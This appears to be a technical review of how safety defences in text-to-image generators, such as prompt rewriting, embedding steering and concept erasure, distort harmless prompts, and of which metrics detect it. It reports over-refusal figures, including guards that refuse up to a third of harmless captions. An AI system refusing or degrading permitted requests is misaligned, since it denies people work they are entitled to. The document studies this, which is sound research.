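# Semantic drift in safety-steered image generation: how defences against harmful images change the meaning of harmless prompts

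## What is semantic drift, and where can a safety defence cause it?

A text-to-image system turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. These systems are trained on very large image collections, much of which is unsorted material from the internet, so they can also produce pornography, gore and other unwanted pictures. Developers add defences to prevent this. Semantic drift is a side effect of such a defence, in which the picture produced from a harmless prompt no longer matches the prompt. For example, someone might type "three golden retrievers beside a yellow vase" and get two dogs, a blue vase or a cat.

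Drift is easy to overlook because a person who gets two dogs will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Even a low rate of drift would affect many pictures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools alone.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from open diffusion models, much of it from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Researchers can inspect that model's components and run the same prompt with a defence on and off. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore good evidence about how drift arises, but weaker evidence about how large it is in a current product.

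### From prompt to picture

A neural network called a text encoder first converts the retriever prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers (strictly, one list for each word or word fragment) that represents the prompt's meaning to the rest of the system. Prompts with related meanings get similar embeddings. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Three golden retrievers". "Three dogs" is closest to it, "Two golden retrievers" is next, and "cat" is far away. So a fairly small change to the embedding can be enough to make the image show two retrievers instead of three.

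A second network, the denoiser, makes the picture. It starts from random noise determined by a number called the seed. At each step, the denoiser uses the embedding and the current noisy picture to estimate the noise in that picture. The program subtracts a little of the estimated noise and repeats. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, explains that the process takes many small steps because removing all the noise at once is extremely hard. The experiments commonly use fifty steps. Stable Diffusion does this work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The words "three" and "yellow" affect the picture only through the embedding.

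Autoregressive models such as Infinity instead build a picture piece by piece, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the language model. These systems still pass text through internal layers before producing a picture, so a defence can act in similar places.

### Classifier-free guidance

Diffusion systems usually strengthen the influence of the prompt with a technique called classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the denoiser makes two noise estimates from the same noisy picture, one with the prompt's embedding and one with an empty prompt. The program then combines them:

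ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + s × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the current noisy picture, c is the embedding, ∅ is the empty prompt, ε is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, and s is the guidance scale. The part in square brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. For the retriever prompt, it is whatever separates a picture of three dogs and a yellow vase from a picture of nothing in particular. Ho and Salimans get both estimates from one network by blanking out the condition at random during training. (They write the rule with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.)

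With a guidance scale of 0, the model does not use the condition, and with a scale of 1 it is the standard conditioned model (*Generative Models*, 2026). Above 1, the model also moves away from the unconditioned estimate. Yousaf and colleagues use 7.5, so each guided estimate is 7.5 times the estimate with the prompt minus 6.5 times the estimate with an empty prompt.

If a defence alters the embedding slightly and the prompted estimate shifts by δ, the guided estimate shifts by 7.5δ. The next step then starts from a slightly different picture, and the difference carries forward.

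### Defences that can only withhold a picture

A prompt filter checks the text before generation begins and refuses requests that it classes as harmful. An image checker examines the finished image. Stable Diffusion comes with an image checker, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes both kinds of check. Neither can cause semantic drift, such as turning three dogs into two, because neither affects how the image is generated.

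A detector can also run partway through generation. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the denoiser's internal activity in the two guidance branches at steps 5, 10 and 15 out of 50, and decides once, after step 15, whether to stop. If the request passes, generation continues unchanged, so the method cannot cause drift. It can still stop a harmless prompt by mistake, and the main comparison sets every detector's threshold so that 5% of benign prompts trigger a false alarm. The paper tests the method on five generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to the newer Z-Image.

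### Defences that can alter a picture

The remaining defences try to deliver a picture anyway, only a safer one, and this is where drift comes in.

**Rewriting the prompt.** A rewriter changes the request before the text encoder processes it. If it replaces a sensitive word with a vague one, the rest of the system will follow the altered prompt and draw the wrong thing. Some deployed products use a similar method. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode trained to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. In a test using only prompts designed to provoke violations, 6.7% of this mode's images broke the policy before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The test doesn't show how often the same training changes harmless requests.

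**Changing the text encoder.** Several defences retrain the encoder so that an unsafe prompt gets the embedding of a safe counterpart. Because every prompt passes through the same encoder, retraining can also move the embedding of the retriever prompt.

**Steering embeddings or activations.** Safety steering shifts the numbers inside the networks while they run, without changing the networks themselves. SAFREE, a widely used method, removes the parts of the embedding that lie along directions its designers associate with toxic content. Activation steering makes similar changes deeper in the generator. In its simplest form, it adds the same list of numbers, the average difference between safe and unsafe examples, for every prompt. In *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) observed that such steering frequently degrades images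 for benign prompts. They worked with Z-Image and Infinity, so the problem isn't confined to old models. Their remedy is a gate, a test that determines whether the steering is applied. When the gate is closed, the shift is multiplied by zero, so the output is identical to the unsteered one.

**Guidance during denoising.** Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third noise estimate to the usual two, conditioned on a text u that lists unwanted content, and pushes the picture away from it:

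ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + s × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − γ], with γ = μ × [ε(z, u) − ε(z, ∅)]

The factor μ is zero wherever the prompted estimate exceeds the unwanted one by at least a set threshold. This comparison is made number by number, and it does not guarantee that γ is zero for a benign prompt. The list also includes "blood" and "weapons", which belong in many legitimate medical and historical scenes. Schramowski and colleagues limit the damage by withholding the correction for the first steps, which lets the composition settle. This may not be enough at the method's strongest setting. *SP-Guard* (2025) describes the correction as covering the entire image and often altering its semantics.

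**Concept erasure** changes the generator's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. The change is permanent and applies to every prompt. The retraining can also remove unrelated abilities, a risk that *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) calls "catastrophic forgetting". Yousaf and colleagues tested prompts that ask for two objects, as the retriever prompt does. Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 34.9% of the time before an erasure method called MACE was applied, and 8.8% of the time afterwards.

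Developers can also filter the training data and retrain, as they did for Stable Diffusion 2.1. This produces a different model, so it is hard to tell which of its peculiarities come from the filtering.

### What counts as drift

Semantic drift occurs when a safety defence makes an image depict something different from what a harmless prompt asked for. Several other things look like semantic drift.

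Over-refusal is the failure to produce any image for a benign prompt. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, count a response as a refusal if the system returns nothing or a fully masked image. They tested five systems on 1,800 benign prompts chosen to sound risky, and average refusal rates ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 51.7% for the web version of DALL-E 3. Drift is harder for the user to notice than a refusal because the system still returns an image that looks like an answer.

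Loss of visual quality is also different from semantic drift. If the prompt asks for three retrievers beside a yellow vase, a blurry image of that scene hasn't drifted, but a beautifully lit image of two retrievers has. Drift and quality loss can even move in opposite directions, so coarse scores such as FID, which measures how realistic a set of images looks overall, can fail to reflect drift.

Even without a defence, the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds, because each seed produces different starting noise. The dogs and their poses change, and sometimes the number of dogs is wrong. One bad picture from a defended system is therefore very weak evidence that the defence caused the error.

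A defence is meant to change the results of harmful prompts, so those changes don't count as drift either. The usual measure of its success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful or adversarial test prompts that still produce an image judged harmful. Across five sets of prompts, Yousaf and colleagues report an average ASR of 67.6% for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.0% with DES, a defence that retrains the text encoder. The harmful requests that still get through make up the harmful-content gap.

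ASR depends heavily on the test. For the same undefended model and Ring-A-Bell family of attack prompts, Yousaf and colleagues report 98.1%, whereas *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) reports 79.7%. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much safer than comparisons across papers. ASR also doesn't measure the effect on benign prompts, so a system that returned a grey square for every request would get 0%, the best possible score.

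Harmful prompts usually have harmless parts too. If someone asks for a nude figure in a bedroom, a good defence changes the figure and keeps the bedroom. Losing the bedroom is a real loss, but it should be counted separately from drift on harmless prompts, because the defence was supposed to change this request.

*DiSCO* (2026), which describes a defence that appends extra words to a prompt, uses "semantic drift" differently, to mean the distance between the embeddings of the original and extended prompts. It reports average similarities between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. These figures are for the text of attack prompts, so they don't show whether a harmless picture kept its content.

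### Why researchers compare with the base model

A generator normally produces the same picture again when the seed, prompt and settings are all fixed. To test a defence, researchers run the prompt on the base model (the same generator without the defence), then run it again with the defence on and nothing else changed. Any difference between the two pictures then comes from the defence. Yousaf and colleagues give every method the same number of steps and the same guidance scale, and Park and colleagues also hold the seeds and the sampling procedure constant in their main Stable Diffusion 1.4 tests.

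But an image can differ from the base model's and still match the prompt. The dogs may face left instead of right, for example, when the prompt didn't specify a direction. *SafeText* (2025), which proposes another defence in the text encoder, evaluates benign images partly by LPIPS, a score of how dissimilar two pictures look. A harmless change of pose can raise that score a lot, while a missing third dog in the background may barely change it.

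The base model also often gets prompts wrong. Yousaf and colleagues tested undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TIFA, a structured score based on questions about each picture's contents, and it got only 63.6% of the counting questions right. It scored 36.9 on the counting part of GenEval, another structured test, while the version with Safe Latent Diffusion scored 40.0. That gap is small and may well be due to chance, since the whole benchmark has only 553 prompts. Still, it shows that a defence can change the base model's output without making it match the prompt less well.

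Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts consisting of a nationality and the word "body". More than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. The prompts don't specify nudity, so a defence that changes the explicit pictures probably brings them closer to what the user wanted.

Measuring drift therefore requires comparing the defended model's image with both the base model's image and the prompt. The first comparison shows whether the defence caused a change, and the second shows whether the change was an error. Measuring drift also takes many prompts and seeds, and even then an average gives only the net effect. A defence that makes ten images wrong and happens to correct six has the same average as one that makes four wrong and corrects none.

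### Which prompts are benign?

A benign prompt is a request that the stated safety policy allows and whose expected image is harmless. The second condition is needed because innocent words can describe an image that looks harmful. Cheng and colleagues exclude "baby asleep in a puddle of red paint" from their benign prompts for this reason.

The retriever prompt is an everyday benign prompt, unrelated to anything forbidden. Safety-adjacent prompts are also benign, but they are close in wording or meaning to forbidden content. Park and colleagues give medical emergencies, historical conflict and combat sports as examples. They found that a simple classifier trained on the text encoder's embeddings mistakes such terms for unsafe ones far more often than it does ordinary terms. Chrabąszcz and colleagues built a dataset that pairs benign prompts with similar harmful ones. In one pair, the benign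 prompt describes a person growing lettuce and herbs in a kitchen hydroponic system, and the harmful prompt describes a hidden room for growing marijuana. A defence could leave the images for everyday prompts unchanged and still distort those for safety-adjacent prompts.

Another benign prompt in that dataset describes a woman in a bikini bottom walking towards the surf. Many people would allow that picture, but a children's drawing app might not. Schramowski and colleagues likewise contrast the needs of a professional artist with those of a four-year-old, so they offer their defence at four strengths. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "benign" has no universal definition. Their benchmark treats educational use of copyrighted material as fair use, although some providers would rather not produce such material at all.

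Policies also change. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in 2025, it replaced blanket restrictions on pictures of public figures with an opt-out, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports. A defence that blurred a politician's face beyond recognition would have been working as intended under the old rules, but under the new ones the blurring would count as drift unless the politician had opted out.

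## How is drift measured, and what do the usual scores miss?

Few of the usual scores compare the prompt, the base model's image and the defended model's image. Yousaf and colleagues list how twelve earlier papers on safety defences checked that the generator still worked well. Eleven reported FID, eleven reported CLIPScore, and nine used captions from COCO, a large set of captioned everyday photographs. Only one, the paper on Safe Latent Diffusion, included a human study. Neither FID nor CLIPScore checks whether an image contains a given number of objects, such as three dogs.

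### FID compares whole sets of images

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images rather than two single images. A network built to classify photographs turns every image into a list of numbers that describes its visual features. The program then computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those lists for each set, and measures how far apart the sets are:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

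The first term is the distance between the averages, and the second reflects differences in how the features vary. A lower score is better, and identical sets score 0. Usually one set contains images generated from COCO captions and the other real COCO photographs. A low FID then means that the generated images, as a group, look like real photographs.

FID's formula doesn't include the prompts. If someone shuffled 10,000 generated images so that the caption about retrievers got a picture of a bus, FID would stay the same. FID can also improve while text match gets slightly worse. When Park and colleagues tested a defence called STG on Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID improved from 24.53 without the defence to 21.74 with it (lower is better), but a CLIP-based measure of text match fell from 0.312 to 0.306.

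*SafeText* and *GRACE* (2026), a paper on concept erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.5, replace the real photographs with the base model's images for the same prompts. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) makes the same comparison with CMMD, a different distance between sets of images. This is closer to a test for drift, because a defence that changes nothing scores 0 and the base model's mistakes no longer count against it. But the shuffled images would still get a perfect score. The comparison also counts every departure from the base model as damage, even when the defended model corrects a mistake.

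### LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS compares two images generated from the same prompt and seed, one by the base model and one by the defended model. A neural network extracts visual features from both images, and LPIPS is the distance between those features. An LPIPS of exactly 0 would rule out drift for that prompt, but a high LPIPS is much weaker evidence of drift, because changes that don't affect the image's meaning also raise it.

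*SafeText* compares seven defences, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version retrained on filtered data. On COCO captions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the worst LPIPS of the seven (0.640, against 0.218 for SafeText) and the worst FID against the base model's images. Yet Yousaf and colleagues found that it follows prompts better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, scoring 79.1 against 76.3 on the structured test TIFA. Its pictures therefore differ a lot from the base model's, but on average they match the prompts slightly better.

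### CLIPScore compares an image with its prompt

CLIP is a pair of networks trained together so that an image and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's embedding and the image's embedding, often multiplied by 100. A higher score is meant to indicate that the image fits the prompt better.

CLIPScore uses the prompt, but it reduces the whole prompt to one list of numbers and the whole image to another. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *TIFA* that CLIP is also poor at counting objects and at reasoning about how the parts of a scene fit together. A picture of two retrievers beside a blue vase still contains retrievers, a vase and the right arrangement, so its CLIPScore may be close to that of a correct picture. In two examples from Yousaf and colleagues, the defended model left out a yellow beak in one image and got the colours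 and number of vases wrong in the other, but both images had higher CLIPScores than the base model's correct ones.

### TIFA and GenEval check the details

TIFA splits the prompt into separate questions. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt, such as objects, counts, colours and relations, and writes questions about them with a choice of answers. A second model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards any question on which the two models disagree. Then a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, answers the remaining questions by looking at the generated image. The score is the share of its answers that match the prompt:

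TIFA = (number of matching answers) / (number of questions)

When Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 of the filtered questions, only 7 turned out to be unreasonable.

In this example with five questions, the prompt is "three golden retrievers beside a yellow vase", and the image shows two golden retrievers beside a blue vase.

| Question | Answer implied by the prompt | Answer from the image | Match |
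|---|---|---|---|
| What animal is in the picture? | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Are the dogs golden retrievers? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many dogs are there? | 3 | 2 | No |
| What colour is the vase? | Yellow | Blue | No |
| Are the dogs beside the vase? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The image gets 3/5, or 0.6, even though most people glancing at it would call it a good match. (The real procedure uses two questions for each element, so this prompt would have more than five.) Only the individual answers show that the count and the colour are wrong, because an image with three retrievers and no vase would fail the last two questions and also get 0.6.

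*GenEval* (2023) uses short prompts that follow a template, like "a photo of three giraffes". An object detector finds the objects in the image, and the program checks their number, colour and position. An image passes only if everything is right, so two retrievers and a blue vase would get 0 instead of 0.6. GenEval can only test things that the detector can find. TIFA also covers activities, materials and locations, and works with any prompt, but it depends on a model to answer much more varied questions.

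Researchers test all these scores against human judgement. People can notice a mistake that nobody thought to write a question about, but collecting their ratings is slow and expensive, and the wording of the task can change their answers. Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore, where 1 would mean that the score ranked the images in the same order as people did. TIFA clearly matches human ratings better, but 0.60 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

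### What happened when researchers scored eight defences again

In July 2026, Yousaf and colleagues tested eight existing defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the full TIFA benchmark of 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. They generated one image per prompt with each model, using a fixed seed, and used the vision-language model Qwen-3-32B to answer the questions. They also used GenEval but left out its position and attribute-binding tasks because the undefended model already fails nearly all of them.

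FID and CLIPScore are computed on 10,000 images generated from COCO captions. ASR is averaged over five sets of prompts aimed at sexual content, using an automatic nudity detector. Of the eight defences, DES, AdvUnlearn, SafeCLIP and SafeRCLIP retrain the text encoder. RECE, MACE and STEREO are concept-erasure methods, and SLD is Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the base model.

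| Defence | TIFA | GenEval | CLIPScore | FID (lower is better) | Average ASR, % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6 |
| RECE | 74.8 (−2.0%) | 56.2 (−7.6%) | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1 |
| SLD | 73.9 (−3.1%) | 58.4 (−3.9%) | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8 |
| DES | 71.6 (−6.2%) | 56.7 (−6.8%) | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | 69.9 (−8.4%) | 46.7 (−23.2%) | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5 |
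| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 (−17.3%) | 54.2 (−10.9%) | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4 |
| MACE | 62.6 (−18.0%) | 36.2 (−40.5%) | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4 |
| SafeRCLIP | 60.7 (−20.4%) | 39.5 (−35.0%) | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1 |
| SafeCLIP | 60.1 (−21.2%) | 39.1 (−35.7%) | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1 |

DES is the clearest example of drift that the other scores miss. Its TIFA score fell by 6.2%, from 76.3 to 71.6, which is roughly 1,200 more wrong answers across the benchmark. The last three columns don't show this decline. Attacks almost never worked, FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23, and CLIPScore fell by only one point.

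The 4.7-point fall in DES's TIFA score is unlikely to be due to chance. Each prompt's score lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation across prompts is at most 0.5. If errors on different prompts are independent, the average over 4,081 prompts has a standard error of at most 0.008, or 0.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 1.1 points. DES's fall is more than four times that limit. RECE lost only 1.5 points, and chance could account for some of that.

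CLIPScore does detect the damage. In the table, it ranks the eight defences in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES. But the best and worst defences are only 3.7 points apart on its scale, so a one-point drop is easy to dismiss. It also doesn't show what went wrong. For images made with DES, the average CLIPScore stayed near 0.30 in every category of prompt, including one where TIFA fell by about 13 points. CLIPScore does fall sharply when the damage is severe. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that it fell from 25.75 to 14.07 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under an erasure method called SAeUron.

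FID is less reliable even for ranking models. DES has a better FID than the undefended model, and AdvUnlearn has a slightly better FID than SLD, although AdvUnlearn's TIFA score is more than ten points lower.

TIFA and GenEval can also rank defences differently. STEREO scores higher than AdvUnlearn on TIFA but much lower on GenEval. Both tests show losses for all eight defences, but small differences in rank shouldn't carry much weight.

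Yousaf and colleagues also propose their own remedy, SAGE, so they have an interest in showing that earlier defences fall short. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), who had no method to promote, found the same mismatch between scores in *Erasure or Erosion?*, a separate study of 17 ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With one method, EAP, FID improved from 17.87 to 17.46 while GenEval fell by 8.6%. With AdvUnlearn, FID rose only to 18.48, but the average score fell by 36.6% on T2I-CompBench++, a structured test of colours, shapes, textures, numbers and spatial relations.

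### Drift and safety do not trade one for one

In the table, the defences that lost the most TIFA don't have the lowest ASR. SafeCLIP lost 21.2% of its TIFA score, more than any other defence, and 38.1% of attacks still worked. SLD lost only 3.1%, but its ASR of 59.8% is not far below the undefended model's. DES lost less than a third as much TIFA as SafeCLIP and brought ASR down to 1.0%.

DES beats STEREO, MACE, SafeCLIP and SafeRCLIP in every column, so the extra drift from those four defences brought no extra safety on these tests. AdvUnlearn is the only one of the eight with a lower ASR than DES, at 0.4%, but its TIFA score is 8.5 points lower. That would be a very large loss for a 0.6-point improvement in ASR, and the improvement might not be real, since two of the five attack sets contain only 124 and 107 prompts.

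Komaei Koma and colleagues' figures show a looser trade-off between removing nudity and following prompts than the consistent one they describe. EraseDiff and Scissorhands damaged the generator most and removed nudity from every test image. But ResAlign-u also reached 100% and lost only 2.8% on T2I-CompBench++, and ACE reached 99.5% while its GenEval score rose by 1.5%. FMN removed only 32% of the nudity and still lost 5.4% on GenEval. The 200 test prompts were existing nudity-related prompts rather than attacks tailored to each defence, so ACE's result doesn't show that it would withstand a determined attacker.

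### Refused prompts can drop out of the average

The TIFA comparison has an image for every prompt, but comparisons that include prompt guards, which refuse some requests outright, often have no image for the refused prompts. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, ran two guards on 3,000 harmless COCO captions. LatentGuard refused 13.53% of them (about 400) and GuardT2I refused 32.87% (nearly 1,000).

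The CLIPScores of LatentGuard and GuardT2I barely reflect the harmless captions they refuse. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LatentGuard scored 33.26 and GuardT2I scored 33.20, compared with 33.42 without a guard. These averages suffer from selection bias because they cover only the captions that the guards let through, for which the generator is unchanged. If each refusal counted as a score of 0, GuardT2I's average would be about 22.3. Zero may be too harsh, but excluding refusals greatly overstates how well the guards handle harmless prompts.

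The same refusals make FID worse. GuardT2I's FID was 38.71, compared with 32.34 for no guard, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the skewed set of captions that remained. LPIPS can get worse too. *SafeGuider* (2025) notes that many external filters return a black image when they refuse, and a black image looks nothing like the base model's picture. A refusal can therefore worsen FID and LPIPS while barely changing CLIPScore, and none of the three scores shows that the user got no picture.

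The bias distorts any comparison between a guard and a steering method. Guards probably refuse the harmless prompts that sound most like forbidden ones, which are also the prompts that steering is most likely to disturb. The guard's average then leaves out the hardest cases, which the steering method's average includes. It would be fairer to publish the refusal rate beside every score and to compare all methods on the same prompts. *SafeGuider* does the first by reporting the share of benign prompts that produce an image. Refusal rates also depend on how strict a guard's settings are, so 13.53% and 32.87% apply only to these two guards as Lee and colleagues ran them.

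### How far can we trust the structured scores?

A structured score depends on the model that does the checking. *EPIC* (2026), a paper about making generators follow complicated prompts, re-examined 227 images that GenEval's evaluator had marked as incorrect. GPT-5.5 disagreed on 190 of them (83.7%), judging them correct. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, and the audit covered only rejected images, so it doesn't show how many bad images had passed.

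GenEval seems to be less reliable for newer image generators. Its scores agreed well with human judgement when it came out, but *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that they have since drifted away from it because GenEval's fixed judge has not kept up with newer models. This should be less of a problem for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is older than GenEval, but it would be a serious problem for a 2026 generator.

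Random mistakes by an automated judge make drift look smaller if they are equally common for the base model and the defended one. Suppose the judge gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random for both. A model whose true score is p then gets an observed score of 0.1 + 0.8p, so a real fall of 5 points shows up as a fall of 4. It would be more worrying if the judge made more mistakes on the defended images, for example because the defence had changed their style, since this could show drift where there is none. Only human ratings could establish whether this happens, and the July 2026 comparison relies on automated judges.

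TIFA's reported 0.60 agreement with people doesn't settle the question either, since Hu and colleagues measured it with a different judge and older generators. Qwen-3-32B is newer and may well be better. But in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual practice of validating such scores on images that are easy to tell apart, against weak competitors. Drift is often a single missing object or wrong colour, so easy images are a poor guide to how well a score detects it. *DynEval* (2026), which introduces a rival score, also shows examples where TIFA's result differs from human ratings.

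It is easy to improve on a score from a single judge and a single image. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image generators, has two vision-language models from different developers answer the same questions, and in its final evaluations it averages scores over four images per prompt.

GenEval scores differ between laboratories, which is another reason for caution. Yousaf and colleagues and Komaei Koma and colleagues both ran the test on undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their scores were almost the same on prompts with two objects, but on counting they were 36.9% and 28.1% respectively, a gap larger than the loss DES caused on that task. With MACE, the two-object score fell to 8.8% in the first study but only to 24.2% in the second.

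### Everyday captions miss the prompts most at risk

Nearly half of TIFA's prompts are COCO captions, and the rest come from general-purpose collections. Few of them are likely to come near forbidden content, so an average score over them is weak evidence of how a defence affects harmless prompts that do, such as a nurse's request for a picture of a wound being dressed. Even Park and colleagues, whose paper is largely about safety-adjacent prompts, measure FID and text match for benign images on COCO and illustrate the safety-adjacent images with examples.

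Komaei Koma and colleagues took 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity and had ChatGPT rewrite each one without it, so that "a naked man" became "a man". They measured how well the images matched the rewritten prompts, using a score based on visual questions. ACE, which had lost nothing on GenEval, lost 14.7% on the rewritten prompts. ResAlign-s, a variant of ResAlign that prioritises safety, lost 5.7% on T2I-CompBench++ and 41.4% on the rewritten prompts. The percentages come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but such a wide gap suggests that ordinary benchmarks understate drift where the risk is greatest.

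Drift also seems to be worse on longer prompts. TIFA prompts average 10.5 words, and DES lowers the TIFA score by 6.2%. Yousaf and colleagues also tested 100 benign prompts averaging 66.4 words, with GPT-4o as the judge. The undefended model scored 56.1 and DES scored 44.5, a loss of about 21%. The sample was small and the judge was different, but people who write long, detailed prompts may lose more than the TIFA figure suggests, because their prompts contain more details to lose.

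### Newer generators have had weaker tests

Yousaf and colleagues repeated the TIFA test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where a defence called AlignGuard lowered the score from 79.1 to 75.9 and left an attack success rate of 36.5%. But that model, like Stable Diffusion 1.4, dates from 2022.

Work from 2026 tests defences on newer generators, but mostly with coarse scores. Park and colleagues tested SDXL, FLUX.1, SANA1.5 and OmniGen2, but reported only a CLIP-based score for how well the images match the text. They computed it on attack prompts, so it doesn't measure drift on everyday requests. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) covers FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Z-Image and measures CLIP similarity on 300 safe prompts. As the researchers increased the steering strength, similarity fell more steeply on Z-Image than on the quick version of FLUX.1. But a fall in CLIP similarity doesn't show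 whether the images lost objects, colours or something less important.

*SafeRoPE* (2026) tests a defence on FLUX.1 with 1,000 COCO captions and reports VQAScore alongside FID and CLIPScore. VQAScore is a question-answering model's estimate of the probability that the image shows what the prompt describes. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024) found that VQAScore agrees with human ratings much better than CLIPScore does. But it gives one number for the whole prompt, so it can't distinguish a wrong count from a wrong colour.

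None of these papers tests the newer generators detail by detail with a defence on and off. It is unclear whether they would drift more or less than older ones. A better generator gets more details right, so a defence could spoil more of them, but it may also be less affected by small changes to its embeddings. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses GenEval 2, the updated benchmark from Kamath and colleagues, to measure improvements from training, not safety, on Qwen-Image-2512, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2-klein. Running the same questions with a defence switched on would give the missing comparison.

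## Which harmless prompts are changed most?

An average such as DES's 6.2% fall in TIFA hides large differences between prompts. Several studies suggest that prompts resembling forbidden content are affected most. Some defences against nudity also spoil pictures of food, which is much harder to explain.

### Prompts close to forbidden content

Park and colleagues measured how close harmless terms come to harmful ones in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They collected 30 terms for each of seven unsafe categories, such as violence and self-harm, and 30 for each of six ordinary categories, such as animals and food. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of unsafe and ordinary terms with one flat boundary. It correctly identified 94.5% of the unsafe terms held out from training.

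The researchers also wrote 150 safety-adjacent terms in five groups: combat sports ("boxing", "referee"), historical conflict ("siege", "war memorial"), medical emergency ("bleeding", "first aid class"), action films ("stunt actor"), and butchery and wildlife ("venison"). The classifier wrongly flagged 27.0% of these terms, compared with 3.4% of the general benign ones.

The size of that gap depends partly on how the classifier was trained. Its safe examples were all ordinary terms, so it never learned that "bleeding" can be harmless. Training it on safety-adjacent examples too would probably reduce such mistakes. The words "doctor", "nurse" and "cooking" also appear in both the ordinary and safety-adjacent lists.

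A second test by Park and colleagues is closer to what a defence does, and works on a similar principle to SAFREE. They found the main directions along which the embeddings of the unsafe terms lie, and removed the part of every embedding along those directions. They then checked how far each term had moved and how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the vocabulary it had kept. The unsafe terms changed most, as intended, followed by the safety-adjacent terms and then the general benign terms. Removing more directions did more damage to the safety-adjacent terms and began to affect the general ones. The order was the same with two other text encoders, T5 and the larger CLIP model used in SDXL.

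All of this evidence comes from text embeddings of single words and short phrases, not from images. A displaced embedding for "first aid class" may still produce a good picture of one. In Park and colleagues' example images, some defences visibly altered the details. The best figures for images are still Komaei Koma and colleagues' results on prompts reworded to leave out nudity, where some defences did far worse than on ordinary benchmarks. Those results fit the pattern in the embeddings, but they cover only prompts close to nudity, not boxing or surgery.

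### Neighbours of an erased concept

Concept erasure allows a cleaner test because researchers can choose which concept to erase and then prompt for a similar one. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used six methods to erase everyday concepts such as "cup", "car" and "blue couch" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, and generated four images per prompt, using the same seeds before and after erasure. They then used CLIP and three question-answering models to check whether the requested concept appeared.

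Saha and colleagues found that erasing a concept did the most damage to the concepts closest to it. This held for both of their measures of closeness, which were the cosine similarity between the two concepts' CLIP text embeddings and the number of size, colour and material words that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one prompt into the other. After they erased "blue couch", for instance, every method failed to generate a blue chair.

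When they erased "cup", the share of "wine glass" prompts that produced a wine glass fell from 91.2% to 47.4% with UCE and 45.1% with RECE, two methods that edit the generator's weights. RECE removed cups slightly more thoroughly, with 8.2% of "cup" prompts still producing one, compared with 9.9% for UCE. The same trade-off was larger across all the erased concepts:

| Method | Erased concept still appears, % (lower is better) | Other concepts appear when requested, % (higher is better) |
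|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
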